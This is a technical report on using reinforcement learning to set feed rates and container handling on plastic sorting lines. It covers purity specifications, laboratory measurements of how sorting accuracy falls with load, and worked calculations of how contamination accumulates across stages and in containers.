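# Safe reinforcement learning for industrial sorting and process lines: keeping purity limits while raising throughput

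## What a sorting line must achieve and what its controller decides

A sorting line divides a mixed stream of material into products that buyers will accept. Its operator earns more by processing more material, but most sorting machines make more mistakes as their load rises. A product with too many mistakes sells at a discount or is returned. A person or a piece of software must therefore decide how heavily to load the line. Reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error, is one way to produce that software. It is still rare in industrial control. *Evolutionary Warm-Starts for Reinforcement Learning in Industrial Continuous Control* (Maus, Frank and Glasmachers, 2026) attributes this partly to the difficulty of training controllers that stay reliable under real conditions.

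### From mixed waste to bales

In a plant that sorts plastic packaging from household collections, for example, wheel loaders drop the waste into the feed in batches, so the flow comes in surges. Machines open the bags and remove metal and film, and a conveyor carries the rest to a row of sorters. These normally use near-infrared light (Küppers, Schlögl and colleagues, 2021, *Influence of material alterations and machine impairment on throughput related sensor-based sorting*). Each sorter performs one task, such as separating PET (the polyester used in drinks bottles) from everything else.

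Inside the machine, a vibrating conveyor spreads the particles onto a belt or a sloping chute. Lamps light them from above, and a sensor records the reflected light. Each type of plastic absorbs near-infrared light in its own pattern, so the software can classify every particle as it passes. The particles then reach a bar of compressed-air nozzles, which blow PET over a dividing plate. The other particles drop on the near side and travel on to the next sorter. *Feasibility Study for Finding Mathematical Approaches to Describe the Optimal Operation Point* (2023), an Austrian study of plastic sorters, describes this layout.

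The ejected PET collects in a container. When enough has gathered, the plant empties the container onto another conveyor and a press squeezes the contents into bales, which go to a recycler. In *Balancing Specialization and Centralization*, Maus, Atamna and Glasmachers (2025) simulated this whole chain with one belt, one sorting machine, five containers and two presses.

In an invented example, 1,000 kg of waste passes the PET sorter in one hour, and 300 kg of it is PET. The nozzles blow out 240 kg of PET and, by mistake, 10 kg of other material. The throughput is 1,000 kg per hour. Purity is the share of the sorted product that is the intended material, here 240 of 250 kg, or 96%. Yield is the share of the wanted material in the feed that ends up in the right product, here 240 of 300 kg, or 80%. The other 60 kg of PET stays with the rest of the waste. Occupation density, the usual measure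 of load, is the share of the sorter's detection zone that particles cover. If particles cover 0.1 square metres of a 0.5 square metre zone, the density is 20%. At a fixed belt speed, the density for a given material rises and falls with throughput, but a tonne of thin film covers far more belt than a tonne of bottles.

Papers define "recovery" differently. *Feasibility Study for Finding Mathematical Approaches to Describe the Optimal Operation Point* uses it to mean ejected mass divided by total input mass, which is 25% in the example. In *Classifying and sorting cluttered piles of unknown objects with robots*, Kujala, Lukka and Holopainen (2016) use "recovery rate" for what this report calls yield, which would be 80% for the same hour.

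Suppose the operator now raises the feed to 1,500 kg per hour with the same mix. The sorter ejects 315 kg of the 450 kg of PET, along with 35 kg of other material. Output rises from 250 to 350 kg per hour, but purity falls to 90% and yield to 70%. Real sorters also lose accuracy as the feed rate rises, because crowded particles overlap under the sensor and an air jet aimed at one bottle carries its neighbour along.

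The operator wants the highest throughput at which the product still meets the required quality. Sorters seldom run at that point. They are usually overloaded or underloaded, depending on how much waste is available.

Other purification processes have the same problem. A distillation column separates liquids by boiling point, and its operator can make the product purer by sending more of the condensed vapour back down the column, but this uses more heat and yields less product per hour. In crystallisation and other batch processes, the operator balances final quality against yield. Control engineers have studied these plants for much longer than they have studied waste lines, and many of the methods come from that work.

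### Who sets the purity limit

The purity limit is the lowest purity at which a buyer accepts a product, and a product below it is off-specification. Sometimes the law sets the limit, but more often whoever processes the material next sets it in a product specification.

The German company Der Grüne Punkt, which organises the recycling of packaging waste, publishes a specification for each sorted product. Its *Rohstofffraktionsspezifikation 325 PET-Flaschen* (2024) requires transparent PET bottles to be at least 98.0% pure by weight. It also limits particular contaminants, with the tightest limit for PVC, at under 0.1%. The smallest truckload it allows is 17 tonnes, which must therefore contain less than 17 kg of PVC. Flexible packaging is harder to sort, and its purity limit is looser. The company's *Rohstofffraktionsspezifikation 323-2 flexible PO-Artikel* (2024) requires 90.0% purity for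 bags, films and similar items made of polyethylene and polypropylene, with PET under 5%.

A bale can reach 98% purity overall and still exceed the PVC limit. A controller that tracks only one purity figure per product cannot detect this.

In the United States, two trade associations, the Association of Plastic Recyclers (APR) and the Recycled Materials Association (ReMA), maintain the common reference specifications. They revised several of them together in 2025, as Smith (2025) reported in the trade publication *Resource Recycling*. The specifications do not bind buyers, who may ask for something else. For bales of PET bottles that also contain some PET trays and tubs, APR's *Model Bale Specification* of September 2022 has three grades by PET content: A at 94% or above, B at 83–93% and C at 73–82%. In the example above, the slower hour's product, at 96%, would make grade A on PET content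 but miss the German limit, and the faster hour's, at 90%, would make grade B.

The European standard for sorted polypropylene waste requires suppliers to tell the receiving party where a batch came from, how much polypropylene it contains and whether it includes hazardous waste, according to iTeh's summary, *EN 15347-3:2025* (2025).

A bale that fails its purity limit costs the seller more as contamination worsens. ReMA's *Guidelines for Plastic Scrap* (2025) allow 2% of unspecified material by weight unless the buyer and seller sign an agreement setting a different limit. Above the limit, the buyer pays less, depending on the amount and type of contamination, and charges for disposing of the contaminants. Under the APR specification, heavier contamination can lead to a downgrade or a rejection. Many buyers reject the entire load if they find a container that once held something hazardous,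 and return it at the seller's expense.

The supplier has to guarantee purity. Der Grüne Punkt reserves the right to take samples, sort them by hand and weigh the parts, but nobody inspects the stream at the nozzles on the buyer's behalf. Every bale carries a label with the plant's number and the production date. The purity limit therefore applies to everything that has accumulated in the bale, including mistakes from hours earlier, while the controller acts on the material passing now.

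### What the controller can change

The most direct control is the feed rate, the amount of waste that enters the sorter in each period. It is the only control in the task that Maus and colleagues built in 2026, where the controller picks an input quantity for each batch and a larger batch lowers the accuracy of both sorting stages that follow.

The controller can also set the belt speed. At a fixed feed rate, a faster belt spreads the particles more thinly but leaves less time between sensing and ejection. *SortingEnv* (Maus, Zengeler and Glasmachers, 2025) lets the controller change belt speed in steps in the basic version of its simulation, and adds a choice of sorting modes in the advanced version. Each mode improves accuracy for one group of materials, so the controller has to match the mode to whatever is on the belt.

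Further down the line, someone must decide when to empty each container. *ContainerGym* (Pendyala, Dettmer and colleagues, 2023) models this decision, based on the last stage of a real waste sorting plant. A container must be emptied completely, and only when a press is free. The best time is when it holds enough material for a whole number of bales, because sending surplus material back uses energy. Waiting for that moment risks an overflow, since the container keeps filling if every press is busy. If it overflows, workers have to stop the plant and restart it.

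Most plants make these choices with conventional controllers. The simplest is a rule-based controller, which follows fixed rules written by people. The one that Maus and colleagues wrote for their five-container line selects the sorting mode for the most abundant material on the belt and empties the fullest container whenever a press comes free. A PID (proportional, integral, derivative) loop corrects the error between a reading, such as belt load, and its target. It adjusts the feed by the sum of three terms, which depend on the present error, the error accumulated so far and how fast the error is changing. PID loops dominate the lowest layer of process control, according to Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, but they need tuning, which is hard when the process keeps changing. They also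 need a measurement, so a plant that measures purity only by hand-sorting samples cannot run a fast loop on purity. Model predictive control (MPC) uses a mathematical model of the process to compute the best sequence of actions over the next stretch of time, carries out the first action, measures again and repeats the calculation. It can respect limits explicitly, but it takes a lot of computation when the model is strongly nonlinear or includes on/off choices, and it needs uncertainty described in a form that the calculation can handle.

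### Reinforcement learning on one sorting task

Reinforcement learning replaces the written rule with a trained one, called the policy, which turns observations into actions. At each step the controller receives an observation of the process and chooses an action. The process then changes state, partly at random, and returns a number called the reward. Training searches for the policy that maximises the expected sum of γᵗ·rₜ over all steps t, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor of at most 1, usually set slightly below 1 so that later rewards count a little less. Process engineers often write the same problem as minimising costs.

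The 2026 feed-rate task is small enough to describe completely. Two materials, A and B, arrive in a changing mixture. The observation consists of seven numbers: the last five measured mixture ratios and the current purities of the two output streams. The action is one number, the quantity to feed in. The reward at each step is

r = 0.25 · (2q/q_max − 1) + f(p_A) + f(p_B)

where q is the quantity, q_max the nominal maximum, and p_A and p_B the two purities. With θ as the purity threshold of a stream, the purity term is

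f(p) = −10 + 10.25 · p/θ, if p is below θ

f(p) = 0.25 · (1 − (p − θ)/(1 − θ)), if p is at or above θ.

With a threshold of 90%, the purity term is 0.25 for a stream at exactly 90% and zero for a perfectly pure one. Because the term peaks at the limit, training pulls purity down towards it and leaves no margin. Below the limit the term falls steeply, to about −0.89 at 80%, but the penalty for a small breach is mild. Raising the input from half of capacity to full capacity adds 0.25 to the reward, which offsets the loss from letting one stream slip from 90% to about 87.8%. A controller trained on this reward may therefore accept a small breach in exchange for higher throughput. Sorting mistakes discourage this because they stay in the container and keep lowering the reward in later steps.

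The observation also does not include the amount of material in the containers, so the controller cannot distinguish a nearly empty container from a nearly full one when both are at 92% purity. A single bad batch would change the purity of the nearly empty container much more.

The policy is a small neural network with seven inputs, two hidden layers of 32 units each, and one output. Its choices are close to random at first. Maus and colleagues trained it for 100,000 steps, split into 1,000 simulated runs of 100 steps each. Simulation suits this training because an untrained controller makes many bad choices, and on a real line each one would put contaminated plastic in a container. The drawback is that the policy learns only the behaviour the simulator models, and this simulator omits physical effects and the noise of a real plant.

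The training algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which most of these sorting and container studies use. PPO runs the current policy with some randomness in its actions and records what happens. A second network estimates how much reward to expect from each situation. If an action turns out better than that estimate, PPO makes it more likely in similar situations, and if it turns out worse, less likely. A large update based on a few lucky runs can ruin a working policy, so PPO removes the incentive to change any action's probability by more than a set fraction, commonly a fifth, in one update. PPO optimizes only the reward, so a purity limit has an effect only to the extent that someone writes it into the reward or enforces it by other means.

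### Two meanings of "safe"

Researchers use "safe" loosely when writing about reinforcement learning for such plants. It can mean keeping the product within specification or preventing harm to people and equipment. *Solving a Real-World Optimization Problem Using Proximal Policy Optimization with Curriculum Learning* (Pendyala, Atamna and Glasmachers, 2024) reports near-zero "safety violations" for a learned controller that empties containers. A violation occurs when a container exceeds its maximum volume of 40 units, which causes a costly stoppage. The paper describes the recovery work staff must do but does not mention injuries.

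Purity limits belong to the product-quality meaning of "safe". The methods for keeping them often come from work on preventing harm, and can be reused because the mathematics is the same. Bloor and colleagues write a single condition for operational, safety, regulatory and quality requirements: at each step, the process state must lie inside an allowed set with probability at least 1 − δ. The set can describe a temperature ceiling in a reactor or 98% PET in a container.

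Breaching a purity limit has very different consequences from breaching a safety limit. A PET bale at 97% purity sells for less or is returned. A container that has dipped below its limit can even recover if cleaner material arrives before the press closes, whereas an overheated reactor may allow no such repair. Much of safe reinforcement learning also deals with harm during training, when the controller is still experimenting. For a purity limit, this concern largely disappears as long as training stays in simulation, where no real bales are made. A plant owner can reasonably accept a rare, small purity breach in return for more throughput, but would not accept the same trade-off for a limit that protects workers. A purity limit can therefore be required to hold at every step, with a stated probability, or only on average.

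## Laboratory measurements of how sorting accuracy falls with load

A sorter's loss of accuracy as its load rises depends on the machine and the material. The most systematic measurements of this effect come from Montanuniversität Leoben, a technical university in Austria. Researchers there can feed a known mixture at a chosen rate into a chute sorter half a metre wide.

### Why a crowded sorter makes mistakes

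The sorter's software groups neighbouring pixels into an object, so it treats two overlapping particles as one. It assigns the whole object to the material that covers most of it. If a flake of polyolefin (the family of plastics that includes polyethylene and polypropylene) lies on top of a PET flake, the sorter lets both drop and loses the PET. If the PET is on top, the nozzles eject both, and polyolefin ends up in the product. The Leoben software cuts any object longer than 35 mm into shorter ones and classifies each separately, but the cut may fall in the middle of a particle.

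Air jets cause mistakes even when the classification is right. A valve opens a fixed time after the sensor detects a particle, and the blast ejects everything in a window around the particle's expected position. *Bayesian Optimization of Process Parameters of a Sensor-Based Sorting System* (Kronenwett, Maier and Längle, 2025) describes how a wider or longer blast hits its target more reliably but, on a full belt, also removes more particles that should have stayed. Plants mostly choose these settings when they commission the machine, so a window that suits a light load may be too large for a heavy one.

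Turbulence adds some randomness, especially for light material. Ludwig, Flitter and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Determination of the Influence of Factors Relevant to Operating Costs*, sorted small plastic flakes and crushed brick on the same laboratory belt. Their purity measurements varied more for the flakes, which on average weighed a fifth as much as the brick particles, and they attributed the difference to air turbulence.

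### 160 runs with red and white chips

Küppers, Seidler and colleagues (2020), in *Influence of throughput rate and input composition on sensor-based sorting efficiency*, tried to remove almost every source of error except crowding. They used 1,000 red and white polyethylene chips at a time, each 3 mm thick, 30 mm wide and about 61 mm long. The sorter used a colour camera to find the white chips and nozzles to eject them. When the team fed white chips one by one, the sorter missed only 0.28% to 0.44% of them, because of bounces and similar mechanical accidents, so nearly all of the losses in the main runs came from crowding.

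The team prepared eight mixtures, with between 5% and 80% white chips, and sorted each one 20 times, using all 1,000 chips in every run. The load depended on how long the chips took to go through, which ranged from one second to about 71 seconds. Feeding them in ten seconds gave an occupation density of 28%. Feeding them in one second gave 279%, which exceeds 100% because the chips had a larger total area than the chute surface that passed under the camera in that time. After each run the researchers separated and counted both outputs by hand.

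Yield fell from about 98% at the lightest loads to about 10% at the heaviest, and the mixture made no difference to it. For densities below 100%, one curve fits all eight mixtures:

y = −5.0564x⁴ + 10.321x³ − 6.2344x² + 0.2105x + 0.9784

Here x is the occupation density as a fraction and y is the yield. If the mixture stays the same, the wanted plastic recovered per hour is proportional to x times y.

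| Occupation density | Yield from the curve | Wanted plastic recovered (density × yield) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| 20% | 0.85 | 0.169 |
| 30% | 0.72 | 0.215 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.238 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 60% | 0.43 | 0.261 |

Raising the density from 30% to 50% feeds 67% more material to the sorter, but it recovers only about 16% more of the wanted plastic. Most of the extra white chips drop with the red ones.

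In the measurements by Küppers and colleagues, yield is nearly flat at first and falls most steeply at a density of about 28%, where each further percentage point of density lowers yield by about 1.3 points. They call this fall exponential, but an exponential curve would fall fastest at the start. The runs also varied more above 27%, since a white chip can be lost or a red one carried off when chips overlap. The formula doesn't work outside its range. It gives a yield of about −40% at a density of 120%, so a simulator that uses it has to cap the load.

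Total product, counting both red and white chips, levelled off at densities of 40% to 60% for most mixtures. It levelled off at lower densities when most of the feed was red, and kept rising to higher densities when the mixture was more balanced.

Purity fell linearly as density rose, and it fell more steeply when the feed contained fewer white chips. Much of this difference arises because a given number of stray red chips lowers purity more when there are fewer white chips in the product. At a yield of 80%, a mixture with 50 white chips puts 40 of them in the product, and five stray red chips reduce purity to 89%. With 800 white chips, 640 reach the product, and five stray red chips leave purity above 99%. The number of stray chips did vary with the mixture, however, and was highest, at about 35, when the colours were fairly balanced. The mixtures with 30% and 40% white chips did not fit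 the otherwise regular order of slopes.

The paper ends with a worked example for one such line, assuming that buyers pay €100 a tonne for product at 95% purity, €80 at 90% and €60 at 85%.

| Occupation density | Purity | Yield | Product (t/h) | Sales (€/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 95% | 81% | 1.85 | 185 |
| 44% | 90% | 56% | 2.78 | 222 |
| 67% | 85% | 41% | 3.45 | 207 |

The paper's table gives the last purity as 80%, but its text gives 85%, which fits a straight line. Using 85%, purity falls by 0.22 to 0.24 percentage points for each percentage point of density. The middle setting brings in the most revenue, which the paper calls "profit" although it deducts no costs. This result depends on buyers accepting all three grades. If the only buyer insists on 95% purity, the sorter has to run at 23% density and makes a third less product than it could at 44%. If the same straight-line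 trend holds at lighter loads, purity reaches 98%, the German limit for transparent PET bottles, at a density of about 10%.

### Real flakes, failed valves and stray paper

In their 2021 study, Küppers and colleagues used the same test stand, this time with its near-infrared sensor, to sort shredded household packaging instead of uniform chips. The machine had to eject PET flakes from polyolefin flakes, all smaller than 30 mm. They ran 204 trials: 64 with the machine working normally, 117 with a block of air valves switched off and 23 with paper added to the feed.

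With everything working, yield was above 97% at throughputs under 15 kg per hour, whatever the mixture. It fell linearly as throughput rose, to around half at roughly 270 kg per hour in some mixtures. It fell faster for the two mixtures with the least PET. The researchers think the feeding method was responsible, because those two went straight onto the vibrating conveyor while the others passed through a hopper that broke up clumps. Additional trials supported this, which suggests that changing the feeder can alter how fast yield falls with throughput, even on the same machine with the same material.

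The share of polyolefin that the jets wrongly ejected rose with load and then levelled off at about 10% in the mixture with 5% PET and about 55% in the evenly split one. These ceilings are about twice and 1.1 times the PET share. At the ceiling in the 5% mixture, a sorter would eject more polyolefin than PET, with about 9.5 polyolefin flakes ejected for every 100 flakes fed, compared with at most five PET flakes. The total amount of polyolefin carried along was greatest when about a third of the flakes were PET. With less PET the valves fire less often, and with more PET there is less polyolefin nearby to carry.

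The failed valves covered 20% of the sorter's width, and yield dropped by about 20 percentage points at every load and in every mixture. Purity fell by less than five percentage points, because the failed valves also stopped ejecting polyolefin by mistake. Küppers and colleagues expect purity to fall more if the failed blocks are scattered across the machine, since jets from neighbouring blocks can still eject polyolefin passing over a failed one.

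The team added squares of office paper, amounting to 5% of the feed's weight, to imitate a poorly working air classifier, the upstream machine that blows light material out of the stream. The squares made almost no difference at low throughput but lowered yield by about 20 points at high throughput, as much as the dead valves did. The team removed the paper before analysing the product, so the trials do not measure how much the paper itself lowers purity.

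The two faults call for different responses. Reducing the feed when yield falls would largely correct the effect of the paper. With dead valves, it would lower throughput and still lose a fifth of the PET. A controller that monitors only purity might not react at all, because purity barely changes. At light load, the dead valves still reduce yield by 20 points while the paper has almost no effect, so running the line slowly for a few minutes would help to tell the faults apart.

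### Why one curve is not enough

Yield fell with load along a curve for the chips and in a straight line for the flakes. Küppers and colleagues tentatively suggest that this is because particle size interacts with the sorting software, which starts to cut objects up at a length of 35 mm. Chips are usually longer than that, so the software cuts them even when they lie alone. Flakes are shorter, so it cuts them only when they touch or overlap. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by varying the size and the software separately.

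The shape of the yield curve affects how much material a controller should feed. If yield falls in a straight line from nearly 100%, the amount recovered per hour peaks when yield reaches 50%, and feeding more after that point recovers less. On the chip curve, the amount recovered is still rising slowly at 50% yield. A controller trained only on the chip curve would therefore keep increasing the feed to the flake sorter after the extra material had begun to reduce PET output. It could also make errors at light loads, where yield is almost flat on the chip curve but already falling on the straight line.

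The Leoben researchers next compared three machines: their own test stand, one manufacturer's chute sorter and another's belt sorter. *Feasibility Study for Finding Mathematical Approaches to Describe the Optimal Operation Point* reports 108 trials with real mixed plastics from a plant that turns waste into fuel. The team fitted statistical models that predict purity from the throughput and composition of the feed, then tested them on the 30% of the data they had held back.

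A single model for all three machines predicted purity poorly. Its typical error was 11 to 12 points of purity, and the better of two versions explained only about a third of the variation. Separate models did much better. Friedrich, Pomberger and Koinig (2023), in *Der optimale Betriebspunkt in der sensorgestützten Sortierung*, give typical errors of 5 points for the test stand (50% of the variation explained), 3 for the chute sorter (75%) and 5 for the belt sorter (87%). On the test stand, coarsely shredded fuel waste also needed a different model from the cleaner flakes used earlier.

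The team also rejects using one model for chute sorters and another for belt sorters. That conclusion is weaker, since it is based on the failure of the pooled model and on a sample of two chutes and one belt. Oddly, machine identity was unimportant when the team ranked the inputs by how much they helped prediction, even though separate models for each machine worked far better than a shared one.

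Even the separate models are too imprecise for a tight purity limit. Their typical error of 3 percentage points equals the difference between a bale at 98% purity and one at 95%. Part of the error probably comes from variation in the sorting itself. *Qualitative analysis of post-consumer and post-industrial waste* (2022) records ten runs on the Leoben stand with the same mass of feed and almost the same duration. Most runs put about 100 g of the target plastic in the product, but the unwanted material ranged from 10 g to 40 g. Purity therefore ranged from 91% to 71% at practically the same load, though these figures are approximate because the masses were rounded to 10 g.

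The effect of occupation density on accuracy also differs between machines. Ludwig and colleagues found that 10% was the highest density they could run with particles under 10 mm, while the chip sorter still had a yield of 95% at that density. *Towards digital twins of waste sorting plants* (Kroell, Maghmoumi and colleagues, 2024) reports that on an industrial-scale sorter, the F1 score, which combines purity and yield, fell by about 0.22 points for each extra percentage point of density. In the priced example with chips, it falls by about 0.9 points per percentage point between 23% and 44% density, about four times as fast. A controller trained on the chip figures would probably run the industrial machine too cautiously.

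A curve of sorting accuracy against load can work well when it is measured on the machine it describes, but many of the simulators used to train controllers use an assumed curve. *Simulating process parameters of sensor-based sorting for plastic packaging waste* (2026) reports measurements of a real sorter at several throughputs and mixtures, and a simulation fitted to them. The researchers then ran two multi-step sorting sequences both in the simulation and physically, and the simulated results were very close to the measured ones.

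### From a steady test stand to a real feed

The Leoben teams kept the feed as steady as they could within each run, because a changing load would have blurred the measurements. In a plant the load fluctuates, and surges reduce sorting performance more than lulls improve it. On the chip curve, a sorter that spends half its time at 10% density and half at 50% recovers about 20% less wanted plastic than one running steadily at 30%, although both receive the same amount of feed. Its average purity is also lower, because it makes most of its product during the crowded periods. A steadier flow can therefore improve both recovery and purity without changing average throughput. Küppers and colleagues suggest using storage bunkers to even out the flow, but warn that they are expensive and that light packaging may jam in them.

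Feed control is also less precise in a plant than on a test stand. *Developing a prediction model in a lightweight packaging waste sorting plant* (Schloegl, Kamleitner and colleagues, 2024) reports two weeks of measurements by the Leoben group and its partners at an operating Austrian plant, where the machine that opens the collection bags controls the feed rate. The machine's fastest setting produced 1.94 times the median flow of its slowest, but the relationship in between was irregular, and one step up in speed lowered the median load at the first sorter. A controller trained in a simulator where more input always means more load would handle this poorly.

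The materials on the test stands were also unusually clean. In the 2021 trials, the researchers first removed films and metal and made sure that the sensor could identify every flake, so that only crowding and ejection could cause errors. Household packaging arrives wet and dirty, with labels and caps of other plastics attached, all of which cause sensor errors at any load. The laboratory curves therefore probably overstate purity at light loads, and they do not show whether dirt makes purity fall faster as load increases.

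The trials also provide little evidence about wear. Runs with the chips lasted at most 71 seconds, and the valve failure of 2021 was deliberate and sudden. In a plant, valves fail one after another and dirt builds up on the camera lens. Ludwig and colleagues ran their experiments in random order partly to keep a gradually dirtier lens from distorting the comparison. A plant lacks this protection, so a curve measured at commissioning gradually becomes less accurate. Kronenwett and colleagues argue that sorters need repeated checks and readjustment as the material and requirements change. Trying all 250 combinations of three ejection settings on their laboratory sorter took 12 to 21 hours of sorting, so they propose a statistical method for choosing the most informative settings to try next.

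### How well a plant can measure purity as it runs

A modern packaging plant can have up to 50 sensor-based sorters, each of which already classifies everything that passes. *Beyond sorting* (Schlögl, Küppers and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the resulting data could also be used to determine the amount and composition of the incoming material. It compared pixel counts in existing camera data from 109 of the chip runs and 63 of the flake runs with the known weights and mixtures.

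Accuracy depended mainly on how much the particles overlapped. The overlap factor is the number of pixels the particles would cover if none overlapped, divided by the number the camera counts. A factor of 2 means that particles lie two deep on average. Plants aim for a factor of 1 to 1.25. Below 1.05, the median error in throughput was +0.3% for chips and −11.6% for flakes, and the estimated share of wanted material was within 2.3 percentage points of the true value. Below 1.25, the error in that share stayed under 5 percentage points. At heavy overlap, the uncorrected chip data showed only about half of the white material actually present, and the camera failed to classify up to 79% of the pixels.

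These results include correction formulas that Schlögl and colleagues fitted to the same trials, so errors on new material would probably be larger. The absolute loads are also uncertain, because the paper gives 0.1 to 5.4 tonnes per hour for the flake runs, while the 2021 paper on those trials gives 5 to 350 kg per hour. The shape of the flake curves is therefore safer to reuse than their scale.

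Some settings on commercial sorters distort the monitoring data, even though they can improve sorting. For example, a manufacturer may count every PET pixel twice to make the machine eject PET more readily, or have it treat a bottle with its cap and label as pure PET. Some manufacturers keep these settings secret, and a change to them can suddenly make a correction formula wrong. Access to sorter data may be improving. Waste Management World's *STEINERT and Eggersmann join forces to unlock NIR sorting data* describes a scheme by a sorter manufacturer and a plant builder to open up such data, with a plant in Liège among the pilots.

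At the Austrian plant, Schloegl and colleagues compared data from an existing sorter in normal operation with data from a separate near-infrared sensor at the same place. The two agreed fairly well on PET, the material the sorter was set up to eject, with 69% of the variation in common, but for polystyrene the figure was 14%. The researchers then used readings from the start of the line to predict the share of the belt that PET would cover at a point 77 seconds downstream. One-minute averages worked best, with the sorter's own data explaining 57% of the variation and the separate sensor's data explaining 67%. The test covered only seven and a half hours of operation, and they predicted the amount of PET on the belt, not the purity of a finished product.

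All of these sensors measure material before it is sorted. To estimate product purity from their readings, a plant also needs a model of the sorter, and such models had errors of 3 to 5 points in the three-machine comparison. The plant can instead place a camera over the product. In the laboratory, Kronenwett and colleagues placed one camera over each output stream and counted the missorted objects.

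Measuring purity precisely takes time because small samples are noisy. If the true purity is p and the camera counts N objects, the variance of the measured purity is p(1 − p)/N. For a product at 98% purity, a count of 100 objects has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish 98% from 97%. With 1,000 objects, the standard error drops to 0.44 points. Halving the error takes four times as many objects, so a more precise reading takes the controller longer to get. Kronenwett and colleagues took a reading every ten seconds and averaged over three to five minutes.

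Their formula covers only the noise from counting and assumes that the camera makes no mistakes. That was nearly true for their material, red and white bricks. With packaging, a camera that misidentifies one PET bottle in 100 would measure a 98% pure product as about 97% pure, however long it counted. Hand-sorted samples can correct a steady bias like this. The plant would also have to convert the count of objects into the percentage by weight that buyers specify.

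Schlögl and colleagues say that sorter data could be used to raise the load up to the quality limit, provided the data are highly reliable. With present measurements, a plant would have to aim for quality some way above the limit. In the chip example, each extra point of purity requires lowering occupation density by four to five points.

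## How sorting errors add up across stages and in containers

The laboratory trials measured one sorter at a time. In a plant, the material one sorter misses enters the next sorter's feed, and the material it ejects collects in a container with what it ejected earlier. Adding up masses is enough to calculate both effects. The numbers in the worked examples are illustrative.

### Two sorters in series

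Two probabilities describe a sorting step. Gershwin (2010), in *Recycling Systems Engineering*, calls them r, the chance that a particle of the wanted material goes to the right output, and q, the chance that any other particle stays out of it. By mass, r is the yield, and 1 − q is the share of unwanted material that the sorter ejects by mistake. Vanegas, Peeters and colleagues (2014), in *Improving Resource Efficiency through Recycling Modelling*, calculate purity from the same two numbers. If c is the share of wanted material in the feed, their formula comes to

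purity = c·r / (c·r + (1 − c)·(1 − q))

As in the chip trials, purity depends on both the feed and the machine. With r = 0.90 and q = 0.95, the product is 96.4% pure when 60% of the feed is the wanted material, but 88.5% pure when 30% is.

Suppose a line receives 60 kg of material A and 40 kg of material B. Stage A is meant to eject A, and stage B is meant to eject B from what remains. At low load, stage A ejects 90% of the A and 5% of the B, and stage B ejects 90% of the remaining B and 10% of the remaining A. At high load, the same 100 kg arrives in less time and both stages are less accurate. Stage A ejects 75% of the A and 15% of the B, and stage B ejects 75% of the remaining B and 20% of the remaining A.

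| Illustrative example | Low load | High load |
|---|---|---|
| Stage A ejects | 54 kg A, 2 kg B | 45 kg A, 6 kg B |
| Purity of product A | 96.4% | 88.2% |
| Feed to stage B | 6 kg A, 38 kg B | 15 kg A, 34 kg B |
| Stage B ejects | 34.2 kg B, 0.6 kg A | 25.5 kg B, 3 kg A |
| Purity of product B | 98.3% | 89.5% |

At high load, stage B makes more mistakes and also receives 15 kg of A instead of 6 kg, because stage A misses more. Product B would be 96.0% pure if only stage B had become less accurate, and 95.3% pure if only stage A had. The ratio of A to B in stage B's feed rises 2.8-fold, and A's probability of being ejected relative to B's rises 2.4-fold. These effects multiply, so product B contains 6.7 times as much A per kilogram of B.

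Stage B's load also rises faster than the line's load, because stage B receives 44 kg of every 100 kg fed to the line at low load and 49 kg at high load. Raising the feed rate by half would raise the load on stage B by about two thirds.

Vanegas and colleagues used measured probabilities to calculate what happens to 1,000 kg of shredded LCD televisions that pass a magnet, then a worker who picks out circuit boards, then an eddy current separator, which ejects aluminium. The worker removes 13 kg of boards and misses 48.9 kg. The separator then ejects 36.3 kg of the missed boards along with 75 kg of aluminium. Based on the masses in the paper's table, the aluminium product is about 65% pure, though its diagram gives 74%. Without the boards it would be about 95% pure, so most of the contamination comes from the boards the worker missed.

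Whole plants can be modelled this way. *Performance evaluation of material separation in a material recovery facility* (Ip, Testa and colleagues, 2018) models a plant as a system of linear equations, with parameters fitted to historical data, and validates the model on a packaging line in Spain. Such equations are linear only if r and q stay constant, but in the example they change with load. *Estimation, Modeling, and Control of Mixed Material Flows* (Maier, 2024) describes a review of 33 published datasets on waste separation, more than 80% of which did not state operating conditions such as the flow rate. A model built on those values can help plan a plant's average output, but a controller that chooses the feed rate needs r and q as functions of load, like the curves measured in the laboratory.

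### Container purity and the cost of repair

The product of each stage drops into a container. Let M be the mass already there and P its purity, and let a new batch have mass m and purity g. The container then holds M·P + m·g of the wanted material in a total of M + m, so its purity becomes

P_new = (M·P + m·g) / (M + m)

This is an average weighted by mass, because buyers define purity by weight, as do Kujala and colleagues for the chutes of a sorting robot. Refineries do a similar calculation when they blend fuels. *Reinforcement Learning-Driven Plant-Wide Refinery Planning Using Model Decomposition* (2025) averages some fuel properties by volume and others by mass. The average is exact for purity, since tipping plastic into a container doesn't change the total amount of PET, but it can be only approximate for fuels, because octane ratings do not combine in proportion.

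As an illustration, a container holds 1,000 kg at 95% purity and receives 200 kg at 80% during a short overload. It now contains 950 + 160 = 1,110 kg of the wanted material in 1,200 kg, and its purity has fallen to 92.5%. If the purity limit is 94%, the line has to add cleaner material. To find how much, set the new purity equal to the limit θ and call the unknown mass x:

(M·P + x·g) / (M + x) = θ

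x = M(θ − P) / (g − θ)

Here M is the mass in the container after the overload, P is its purity, and g is the purity of the material that arrives from then on. With M = 1,200 kg, P = 92.5%, θ = 94% and g = 96%, the container needs 1,200 × 1.5 / 2 = 900 kg of this purer material to get back to 94%. That is 4.5 times the 200 kg of poor product that lowered the purity.

The result depends heavily on the denominator, which is the difference between the new material's purity and the limit. If the new material were 98% pure, 450 kg would be enough. At 95%, the repair takes 1,800 kg, and at 94% or below no amount is enough. A line that normally runs just above its limit earns the most when nothing goes wrong, but it can hardly recover from a mistake.

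### Purity as a reserve

The same calculation is simpler if the controller tracks the container's purity reserve, M(P − θ), which is the mass of wanted material beyond what the limit requires. Each new batch changes the reserve by m(g − θ). In the example, the reserve starts at 10 kg, the overload lowers it by 28 kg to −18 kg, and the 900 kg of cleaner material brings it back to zero. With the original reserve, the container could have taken about 71 kg of material at 80% purity and still met the limit.

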